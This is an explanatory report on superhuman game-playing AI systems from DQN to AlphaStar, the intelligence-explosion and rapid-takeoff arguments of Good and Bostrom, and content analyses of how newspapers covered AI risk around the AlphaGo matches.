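# Superhuman Game-Playing AI in the Press and Public Debate, and Fears of Rapid Takeoff

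## The game-playing systems and the idea of rapid takeoff

Between 2013 and 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) systems matched or surpassed expert human play in several Atari video games, Go, two-player poker, the team game Dota 2 and the war game StarCraft II. Most of these systems came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco. During this period, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others publicly warned that AI might one day threaten humanity. Journalists, Go players, bloggers and AI researchers argued over whether the games were relevant to these warnings. Much of the argument was about "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last months, or a few years at most.

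In this debate, "superhuman" means better than the best humans at a specific task. A superhuman Go program may be useless at everything else. Researchers call a system that does one kind of task "narrow AI", and every system described here was narrow.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a vast number of positions and scoring them with rules that experts had written and tuned by hand. People had once reasonably supposed that a machine would need much general intelligence to play chess that well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a special-purpose algorithm had turned out to be enough.

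DeepMind's Atari player contained almost no such rules. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A neural network took in the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the points still to come after each possible joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate. Training compared the estimate for the action taken with the points just scored plus a slightly discounted estimate for the best next action, and adjusted the network to narrow the gap.

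The program used the same design and settings for seven games. It averaged 168 points at Breakout, against an expert human's 31, and also beat the human at Enduro and Pong. It fell far short on three others, including Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed those failures to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of play. *Nature* published a fuller version of the work in 2015. Although the method carried over between games, a network trained on one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

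Go was a harder target. The game has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves a turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no program can read out every line of play. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016, when Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, announced the first win by a program over a human professional on the full-sized board. They called it "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". (Bostrom's book, two years earlier, had also guessed about a decade for beating the world champion.)

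In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history. It won the first three games and lost the fourth, as Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) reported during the match. The final score was 4–1. In May 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

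A Go program has to decide which lines of play to examine and judge positions long before the game ends. AlphaGo had a neural network for each task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, describes how DeepMind trained them. A "policy network" first learned to predict the moves that human experts had played. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A "value network" learned from the stronger copy's games to predict the winner from a given position. DeepMind also trained a small, fast model to choose moves when playing games out to the end.

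During a game, AlphaGo joined these parts in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeated four steps many times before each move:

1. Select. Starting from the position on the board, the program followed the tree of moves it had already examined, taking at each point the move with the highest score. That score was the move's average result so far plus a bonus for moves that looked promising and had received few visits.
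2. Expand. On reaching a position outside the tree, the program added it, and the policy network gave each possible reply a probability.
3. Evaluate. The value network estimated the chance of winning from there. The fast move-picker also played the game out to the end (a "rollout"), and the program mixed the two answers.
4. Back up. The program carried the result back along the path, updating the average and the visit count of every move on it.

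When the thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

The scoring rule in the select step largely determines which moves the search examines. In the form that AlphaGo's successor used, a move's score is Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n), where Q is the move's average result, P is the probability from the policy network, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, move A has had 100 visits with an average of 0.55 and a P of 0.1, and move B has had one visit with a result of 0.50 and a P of 0.3. A scores about 0.56 and B about 2.01, so the search visits B next. If B's average stays at 0.50, its score falls below A's after about 60 visits, and the search returns to A. The policy network therefore directs the search toward certain moves, but the search visits them less often if their results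 stay poor.

Somewhat surprisingly, the policy network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger one that had learned by self-play. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) says this is probably because human players consider a varied set of good moves, while self-play had narrowed the network towards a single best one.

The procedure also shows why AlphaGo was of no use outside Go. The search looks ahead by simulating moves without error, which is possible because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a win or a loss. Few tasks outside board games meet these conditions.

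### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero took away

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a program that knew the rules and began from completely random play. DeepMind had also removed the hand-engineered features that earlier versions received along with the positions of the stones. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer used rollouts.

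AlphaGo Zero trained by playing games against itself, using a neural network and search together. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it had overtaken AlphaGo Master.

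In December 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and then played a 100-game match against it without losing a game. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

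The four-hour figure measures only elapsed time, during which AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. The word "general" in the paper's title describes the learning method. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the AlphaZero that played chess could not play Go, and people still had to encode each game's rules, board and moves. Still, mastering three games with one method is a stronger result than mastering each with a different method.

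### Games with hidden information

Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, so the kind of search AlphaGo used does not carry over directly. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top specialists. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), its developers called this the first AI victory over top humans in no-limit poker. For the first half of each hand, Libratus looked up a strategy it had computed beforehand. From the third betting round on, it computed a finer strategy for the rest of the hand and recomputed it after each of the opponent's bets. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) specifies that the game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has two players. Libratus did not address the different problem of playing at a full table.

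OpenAI showed a one-against-one player for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for each other's base, in August 2017. On 13 April 2019 its five-player team, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system could handle 17 of the game's 117 heroes, that the match left out certain items, and that hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

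OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though the human side had abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The system could not adapt by itself when the publisher changed the game or the researchers expanded what it could see and do. The researchers had to modify the network by hand and continue training it, which they did more than twenty times in ten months.

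StarCraft II, a war game in which each player directs hundreds of units across a partly hidden map, was DeepMind's last big target of the period. In August 2017, Calderone, Keet and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, could report only agents that reached novice level on small practice tasks. By 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This made it a Grandmaster but not "superhuman" as defined above, since the remaining 0.2% includes the best players. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) adds that AlphaStar reached this level only when its training started from human demonstrations, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned the simpler game of Go without human examples.

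### Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's takeoff

The idea of a rapid takeoff is much older than these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the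 twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's argument concerns what happens after the machine exists, so the failed date does not damage it. But the argument does not show how much better a machine's successor would be, or how soon it would be built. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good also started from a machine already far beyond any human, so he said little about the progress from human level to that point.

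In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. His earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. It excluded companies and the scientific community because they do worse than a single human brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. The book called a takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

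His reasoning runs through a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise as AI neared human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would help improve itself. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system supplies most of the effort. He also saw ways recalcitrance might be low. For instance, a project could buy more hardware, or a system that had learned to read well could take in the contents of the internet.

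The equation is close to a definition, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions put into it. Suppose the effort after crossover is proportional to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which no physical system will do. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, the machine improves itself at a constant rate and there is no explosion. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which nobody had measured.

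*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collected several sceptics' objections to the idea of rapid takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, which cannot all be improved in one place. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds its progress, which weakens the link between effort and results. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that growing complexity might set a limit on AI, as it may on human intelligence.

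Researchers usually measure a takeoff from the point at which AI reaches "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. Bostrom used a survey's definition of HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) tried to define it more precisely for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His definition requires the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of listed occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The choice of definition affects how fast the takeoff looks. A machine that has only just reached human level at the last occupation on the list will probably be far beyond it at many others, so AI may appear to pass human level quickly partly because of how that level is defined.

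### Four claims that are easy to run together

The public argument over games and danger involved at least four separate claims:

1. Advanced AI may one day be dangerous.
2. Human-level AI is near.
3. Takeoff after human-level AI would be rapid.
4. Results in games are evidence for claim 2 or claim 3.

An engineer could consistently accept claim 1, that machines more capable than people would be hard to control, and reject the other three. She might expect no such machines for a hundred years, think they would then improve gradually over several generations, and regard AlphaGo as only an excellent Go program. She might even favour starting safety research now, if she thinks the control problem will take a century to solve.

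Bostrom held claims 1 and 3 but not claim 2. He wrote in the preface that it was no part of his argument that AI stood "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", or that anyone could predict the date with precision, though he thought superintelligence somewhat likely within the century. In another paper he wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent, but that going from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than reaching human level. Brundage complained that newspaper opinion pieces often missed this combination of views and tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing things that current AI could not do. Such a list is evidence against claim 2 but not against claim 1.

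Claim 4 is about evidence, and game results can be used to argue for either slow or fast AI progress. In 2015 Muehlhauser described how someone who measured progress by video games might conclude that human-level AI was a long way off, because the most general system could not yet beat the whole Atari library. Two years later, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but still counted the speed of its gains as evidence that AI could advance very fast.

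## What content analyses of newspapers found

The Reuters Institute, an Oxford centre that studies journalism, thought the research suggested that coverage of AI was too friendly to the industry. Computer scientists often complained instead that reporters were frightening people. The Guardian quoted Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calling the coverage "sensationalised crap". Others in the industry complained in private that the coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

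Content analysis is the usual way to test such a complaint. Researchers sample articles, have coders label each one by fixed rules, and count the labels. Some labels record an article's topic. Others record its framing, meaning the way a writer selects and emphasizes some aspects of an event so that a certain reading seems natural. For the years of the game-playing systems, these studies mostly found at least as much hope as fear. They also found that the fear of losing control of AI was very rare at first but growing.

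### Thirty years of The New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched all of the more than three million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired a 2009 panel of AI scientists on the field's long-term future, and the panel's meeting became a front-page story.

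Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, both on five-point scales. They also ticked boxes for hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or the loss of jobs. Fast and Horvitz averaged the optimism ratings for each article and called it optimistic if the average was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below.

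Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009 as the Times wrote more about AI. The ratio is rough, though. Workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, compared with 97% on whether it was about AI at all. An article with an average rating of 3.1 also counted the same as one with an average of 5. Optimism covered any good news about AI, such as the time a self-driving car might save its owner, so an optimistic article may have nothing to do with the long-term future.

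The label closest to this report's subject is "loss of control". Fast and Horvitz defined it as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave the example of Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The share of AI articles with this label more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. A separate label covered a harmful "singularity", a popular name for the kind of runaway change that Good had described. Neither label shows how soon a writer expected the danger, or whether the writer expected a rapid takeoff.

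AlphaGo can't have contributed much to the rise, because the data stop in May or June 2016 (Fast and Horvitz give both months), at most about three months after it beat Lee Sedol. They illustrate the growing worry with articles from before the match, a 2009 story about scientists debating limits on AI research and a 2015 article explaining why Musk and Hawking were concerned.

Chess was among the keywords most strongly tied to the newspaper's AI articles in the late 1990s, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The keywords that Fast and Horvitz selected for 2010 to 2015 include "doomsday" and "driverless vehicles" but no game, although they note that "computer games" stayed strongly linked to AI after the 1990s.

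To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise loss of control, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend looked much the same. A hand check of 100 posts put the program's precision at 0.8, meaning that about four in five of the posts it picked out concerned loss of control. Reddit users often discuss news stories, so the two trends may partly have the same cause.

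### What one vote does to a rare label

The count of 231 mentions depends on how many workers had to agree. Fast and Horvitz tested different agreement thresholds on another concern, military uses of AI. They checked by hand whether each paragraph flagged by at least one worker expressed that concern. Precision is the share of accepted paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that are accepted. The last column below applies their figures to 100 flagged paragraphs.

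| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Paragraphs accepted, out of 100 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100, of which 19 are wrong |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 48, none wrong |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 15, none wrong |

Fast and Horvitz chose the one-vote rule because many of the concerns were rare and a stricter rule would have left too little to count. Recall in the top row is perfect by construction, because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers had passed over, and any mentions there are missing from the calculation. Fast and Horvitz acknowledge this and call the figure a proxy.

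If the labels for loss of control followed the same pattern as those for military uses, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be real and 44 would be mistakes. The two-vote rule would have kept about 110. But precision is probably worse for a rarer label, because workers read the same paragraphs for every concern and so would make about as many careless ticks for each. Suppose careless ticks put a false label on 1% of the paragraphs, or about 85. If 450 paragraphs carry the label for a common concern, 81% of those labels are right. If only 231 carry the label, 63% are right.

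Errors of this kind would tend to hide the upward trend rather than create it, because they add roughly the same amount to every year's share. If the true share of articles rose from 1% to 5%, and errors added one percentage point each year, the measured share would rise from 2% to 6%, which is a threefold increase instead of a fivefold one. The trend would be in doubt only if workers applied the label more readily to later articles, which could have happened. A worker who saw Musk's name in a 2015 paragraph about killer drones might well have ticked "loss of control" too, and under the one-vote rule, one such worker was enough for the label to count.

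The small numbers are a bigger problem for the claim that the concern "tripled". The Times published few articles on AI in the 1980s, and only a handful of those can have mentioned loss of control, so one or two more or fewer would change the starting point a good deal. It's safer to conclude that the concern became clearly more common than that it tripled.

### Benefits and risks in five American newspapers

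Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied more newspapers over a shorter period. They searched The New York Times, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post and the New York Post for "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399 articles from the results, in proportion to the output of each newspaper and each year. Three graduate students coded whole articles. Their agreement on a trial set of 40 averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

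Chuan and her co-authors give a total of 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference, 274, is the count for the Los Angeles Times, so the total may include that paper twice. The New York Times supplied 67% of the articles if the smaller total is right and 59% if the larger one is. The results therefore reflect its coverage more than a reader would expect from a study of five newspapers.

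The sample covers a different period from Fast and Horvitz's. Based on the yearly percentages, it has about ten articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016, 123 from 2017 and 142 from 2018. More than four-fifths of the articles date from 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match, or later.

The main topic was business in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, and "threat" in 34 (8.5%). Half of the "threat" articles discussed benefits as well as risks.

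Chuan and colleagues state in their text that 52.9% of all the articles (211) mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6% (190) at least one risk. But when they sort the articles into groups, 96 discuss only benefits, 89 only risks, 99 both and 115 neither. That makes 195 articles with a benefit and 188 with a risk, and a gap of seven articles in a sample of this size could easily be chance.

The press may have moved to some extent from two-to-one optimism to an even balance, since the number of negative articles grew, especially in 2018. But the studies measured different things. Fast and Horvitz asked workers for an overall impression, while Chuan's coders recorded whether an article mentioned any risk. Their list of risks included the technology's shortcomings, so an article about a voice assistant that misheard its owner would count. Shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy were among the risks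 mentioned most often.

The coders also used a three-point scale to rate how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Scores were low for threats to human existence, for "runaway train" scenarios, in which nobody can stop the technology, and for "Pandora's box" scenarios of unforeseeable harm. Reporters who raised the possibility of disaster seldom explained how it would happen. A reader could have seen the idea many times without learning Bostrom's reasons for it or others' reasons for doubting him.

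### Whom the reporters quoted

Company sources appeared in 64.7% of the articles that Chuan and her co-authors sampled, and scientists in 29.1%. The pattern was similar in Britain, where Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream news outlets. It found that coverage often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do and paid little attention to disputes over its effects. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or other industry initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%.

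Right-leaning outlets emphasised worries about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised worries about ethics and discrimination. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, but that figure doesn't measure how often they repeated his warnings, because reporters also covered his companies for other reasons.

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often major news outlets since 1980 had named the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the academics were never mentioned. Company press offices may have brought affiliated academics this attention. Companies may also have hired people who were already famous, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

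Interviews in the same study help explain how a few voices could become so prominent. Journalists short of time went back to people who gave quick, usable quotes, and some admitted to reworking quotes from other outlets' stories. A researcher who had appeared in one article was likely to appear in more. The same habits would spread a striking warning from a celebrity, even if most of the press releases reporters received were cheerful.

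### Tone around the Lee Sedol match

Several studies used software to label more articles than people could read. The AI Index (2018), an annual collection of AI statistics, reported the shares of popular articles on AI that the media-analysis firm TrendKite classed as positive, negative or neutral. The positive share rose from 12% in January 2016 to 30% in July 2016 and stayed near 30% afterwards. Those six months include the announcement of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and its match against Lee Sedol.

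The change can't confidently be attributed to AlphaGo, since companies were announcing AI products throughout the period. Software that scores words may also count "win", "victory" and "champion" as positive regardless of what the article argues. But the figures fit poorly with the idea that the match set off a wave of mostly fearful coverage. The previous year's edition differed slightly on what followed the match. According to the World Economic Forum's (2017) summary, coverage was far more positive than negative overall, but positive articles dipped in the second half of 2016 and negative ones increased a little.

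In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) set out to test the scientists' complaint that negative news coverage, full of images from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public worry about AI. They called this belief "Terminator Syndrome". They ran Google's sentiment-analysis tool on news data from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. They were concerned that scientists who believed the claim would avoid journalists and the public.

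The result is evidence against general hostility in the press. It is weaker evidence about fear of advanced AI, because a sentence can describe danger in neutral language. "Some researchers think AI could end human life" is fairly neutral, for example. "The machine's beautiful move crushed a beloved champion" mixes warm words with violent ones, so its correct score is unclear. Fast and Horvitz had used human readers because they held that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism about the future.

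*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from a Georgetown University think tank, looked for four particular frames in news coverage of AI instead of measuring its general tone. Of the 125,567 articles it found that mentioned AI in 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, only 2.6% used any of the four. The most common frame, which presented AI as a competition between countries or companies, occurred 1,702 times. "World Without Work" occurred 688 times, "Economic Gold Rush" 670 and "Killer Robots" 480.

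The "Killer Robots" frame was mainly about autonomous weapons, but its search terms included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control", so it also captured some articles on the dangers that concerned Bostrom. It appeared in about 0.4% of the articles on AI. That figure probably understates the level of alarm, because a reporter can describe machines taking over without using any of the listed phrases, and the collection included many press releases and stock-market reports, which seldom discuss such dangers.

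Neither Imbrie and colleagues nor Chuan found that coverage of AI's dangers peaked in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. "Killer Robots" articles peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015 and then declined. These articles mentioned Musk more often than any other person. Imbrie and colleagues link the peak to a campaign against autonomous weapons, and a smaller rise in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones. Chuan's coders found that their "threat" topic was highest in 2018. They were labelling a broader category in a much smaller sample, so the two results need not conflict.

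A frame's share of articles can fall while the number of articles using it grows. In 2020 "Killer Robots" was the rarest of the four frames, at 0.2% of AI articles, but 96 of its 480 occurrences came from that year because so many more articles mentioned AI. Someone who read all the coverage would have seen the frame more often than the falling percentage suggests, which may partly explain why AI researchers felt surrounded by such stories even though they were rare in the counts.

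The New York Times used the "Killer Robots" frame more often than any other outlet. The frame made up 121 of the newspaper's 312 uses of the four frames, or 39%, compared with 14% across all sources. Because the Times was the only newspaper Fast and Horvitz studied and the source of most of Chuan's articles, the two best-known studies probably overstate how much of this fear appeared in the American press as a whole.

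### Chinese and American coverage of AlphaGo

These studies all examine AI coverage as a whole. The main quantitative comparison of AlphaGo coverage looked at Chinese and American press accounts of the program and its match with Lee Sedol. The Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

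The explanation is plausible. Go originated in China, and a Chinese reporter could assume that readers knew the game and would care how it was played. An American reporter had to explain why readers should care about a board game most of them had never tried, and the future of humanity was an easy reason to give. But other differences between the two countries could also explain the result. The Chinese state controls much of the press and was promoting AI as an industry, which gave editors a reason to be reassuring. Newspapers in the two countries may also have assigned the story to different desks. Sports writers tend to write about the players and the moves, while technology writers are more likely to ask what the machine will do next.

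Lee was also South Korean, so no Chinese champion had lost. Coverage of the match against Ke Jie in May 2017 could help separate some of these explanations, though a single match can't decide between them. If familiarity with Go made Chinese coverage calm, it should have stayed calm when China's best player lost, but if distance from the loser mattered more, the tone should have darkened. Comparing coverage of a system unrelated to Go would also help, because a gap that persisted there would suggest that the cause was culture in general or control of the press.

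The finding is also a comparison. It shows only that fewer of the American articles presented AlphaGo as harmless, not that most of them presented it as a threat.

### Newer studies

Research on later coverage has mostly found a similar mixture, though the subject is now chatbots more than games. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (*Disappointment or hype?*, 2026) examined three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing the AI tools were their developers or vendors. This fits the earlier evidence on sources and suggests that a reporter's choice of sources has some influence on how hopeful the article is.

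*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It classifies 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, which leaves about three-quarters neutral. Positive headlines outnumber negative ones by more than three to one, close to the ratio Fast and Horvitz found, though they measured the optimism of articles rather than the sentiment of headlines.

*The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using generative AI, describes a large study of global news with a different result. Most headlines were again neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively about 24% of the time. Tone also varies with the subject. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, coders judged 78 of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health positive and four negative.

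Negative coverage of AI is often about something other than runaway machines, so a rise in negative articles doesn't necessarily reflect growing fear of takeoff. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles from liberal- and conservative-leaning American outlets. The liberal outlets were more averse to AI, and the analysis traced the difference to their concern that AI would magnify social biases. Media sentiment towards AI also became more negative after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, an event unrelated to AI's capabilities.

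### Whether the press was alarmist

The counts show that coverage was not alarmist in the sense that the typical article warned of disaster. The typical article was about a business or a product and quoted somebody from a company. If it took a side, it was at least as likely to be hopeful as worried. In Chuan's sample, most of which came from the newspaper that used the "Killer Robots" frame more than any other, threat was the main topic of about one article in twelve.

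A weaker charge, that stories about losing control of AI became more common, holds up better. They increased in number and, at least until 2015 or so, as a share of the coverage. A frightening article that runs on the front page or that thousands of people pass on also has more effect than its share of the total suggests, but none of these studies weighted articles by how many people read them. Most analysed only text, so they would count a sober article as sober even if it ran under a picture of a *Terminator* robot.

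"Alarmist" can also mean that reporters exaggerated, but the counts are little help in judging this because coders recorded whether an article mentioned a danger, not whether it claimed more than its sources did. They could apply the label "loss of control" to both a careful summary of Bostrom's book and a story claiming without evidence that AlphaGo would soon control people. The closest measure of quality is specificity, which was low for the existential warnings. This suggests that the warnings were vague more than that they were exaggerated.

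The counts also provide almost no evidence about three of the four claims set out earlier. A label such as "loss of control" records only that an article raised the first claim, that advanced AI may be dangerous. Fast and Horvitz took the trend to suggest a growing public belief that "we may soon be capable of building dangerous AI systems", although their workers had no label for "soon" and were labelling newspaper paragraphs, not surveying the public. No coder in these studies recorded whether an article predicted a rapid takeoff or cited a win at Go as the reason to expect one.

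## How organisers and reporters presented the matches

Dated records survive of AlphaGo's announcement, its matches and much of the commentary, so it is possible to trace fairly closely where a phrase came from and how it changed before it reached readers, which counts of labels can't show. Several of the words that critics later held against the press, especially "intuition", came from DeepMind.

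### From DeepMind's paper to the "oracle"

The abstract of the January 2016 AlphaGo paper is dry. It describes the networks and the search and gives the result against Fan Hui, without using the word "intuition". Its only boast is that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away.

In a post for general readers on 27 January, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, wrote that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel" (Hassabis, 2016, in *AlphaGo*). A more technical post the same day presented Go as the next in a series of games that computers had mastered, from noughts and crosses in 1952 through checkers and chess to Atari (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, in *AlphaGo*). Reporters could therefore present the program as a machine that had acquired a human faculty or as the latest in a long series of milestones.

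*Game over?* (Le Roux, 2016) reported that Go required "intuition" rather than brute processing power, and attributed the contrast to the program's makers. The next morning's Daily Telegraph headline, "Robot wins mind game by playing like a human", called the program a robot and gave no source for the comparison with human play. The headline appears in a list of media mentions in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

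In *A Basic Lack of Understanding*, Cook (2018) blamed the engineers more than the journalists for this sort of language. Cook, who researches AI that designs video games, pointed to an interview in The Independent in which DeepMind's David Silver called AlphaGo's search "something akin to [human] imagination". He compared it with a 1950 Telegraph story about an early British computer that its engineers had called a "brain". Silver's metaphor has some basis, because the program tries out moves that nobody has played and estimates where they lead. But people can imagine things other than Go moves, and a reader who saw the word without that explanation would naturally credit AlphaGo with more than it had.

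Before the Seoul match, Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Hassabis had contrasted the "narrow" AI of Deep Blue with the "general" AI of AlphaGo. AlphaGo played only Go, but its learning method was more general than Deep Blue's hand-written rules. Hassabis was probably referring to the method, but the report applied "general" to the program itself.

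*Nature* published the paper with an editorial called "Digital intuition", and the libertarian magazine *Reason* quoted its main passage. The editors observed that a person could hardly check AlphaGo's working, and that similar networks were already recommending financial transactions. "The machine becomes an oracle; its pronouncements have to be believed," they wrote. If a conventional computer tells an engineer where to put a rivet in an aircraft wing, the engineer can examine the assumptions and calculations behind the advice, but intuitive machines, the editors wrote, "will need more than trust: they will demand faith".

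This worry is about opacity and doesn't depend on machines becoming smarter than people. A network that turns down loan applications for reasons nobody can find raises the same problem. The editors overstated it when they described AlphaGo's moves as "invariably correct", since the program lost a game to Lee Sedol less than seven weeks later. They also left out testing. Someone who can't follow a program's reasoning can still measure how often it is wrong on cases with known answers. The editors' worry is more justified for new cases unlike any in the test, because those errors are harder to test for.

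Reason's own commentary added a verse from the Epistle to the Hebrews on the nature of faith and asked whether an age of "computational thaumaturgy", or wonder-working, was about to begin. Each writer after the abstract had built on the most striking word in the previous account, though none had invented a fact.

### The Seoul match as a media event

Media scholars call an occasion such as the Lee Sedol match a "media event". Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz use the term for a staged occasion that organisers and broadcasters plan together, that interrupts ordinary routine, and that comes with a script for interpreting it. *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) applies the idea to AlphaGo and describes how narrators, introductions, schedules and profiles of the participants prepare an audience to see what the organisers want it to see.

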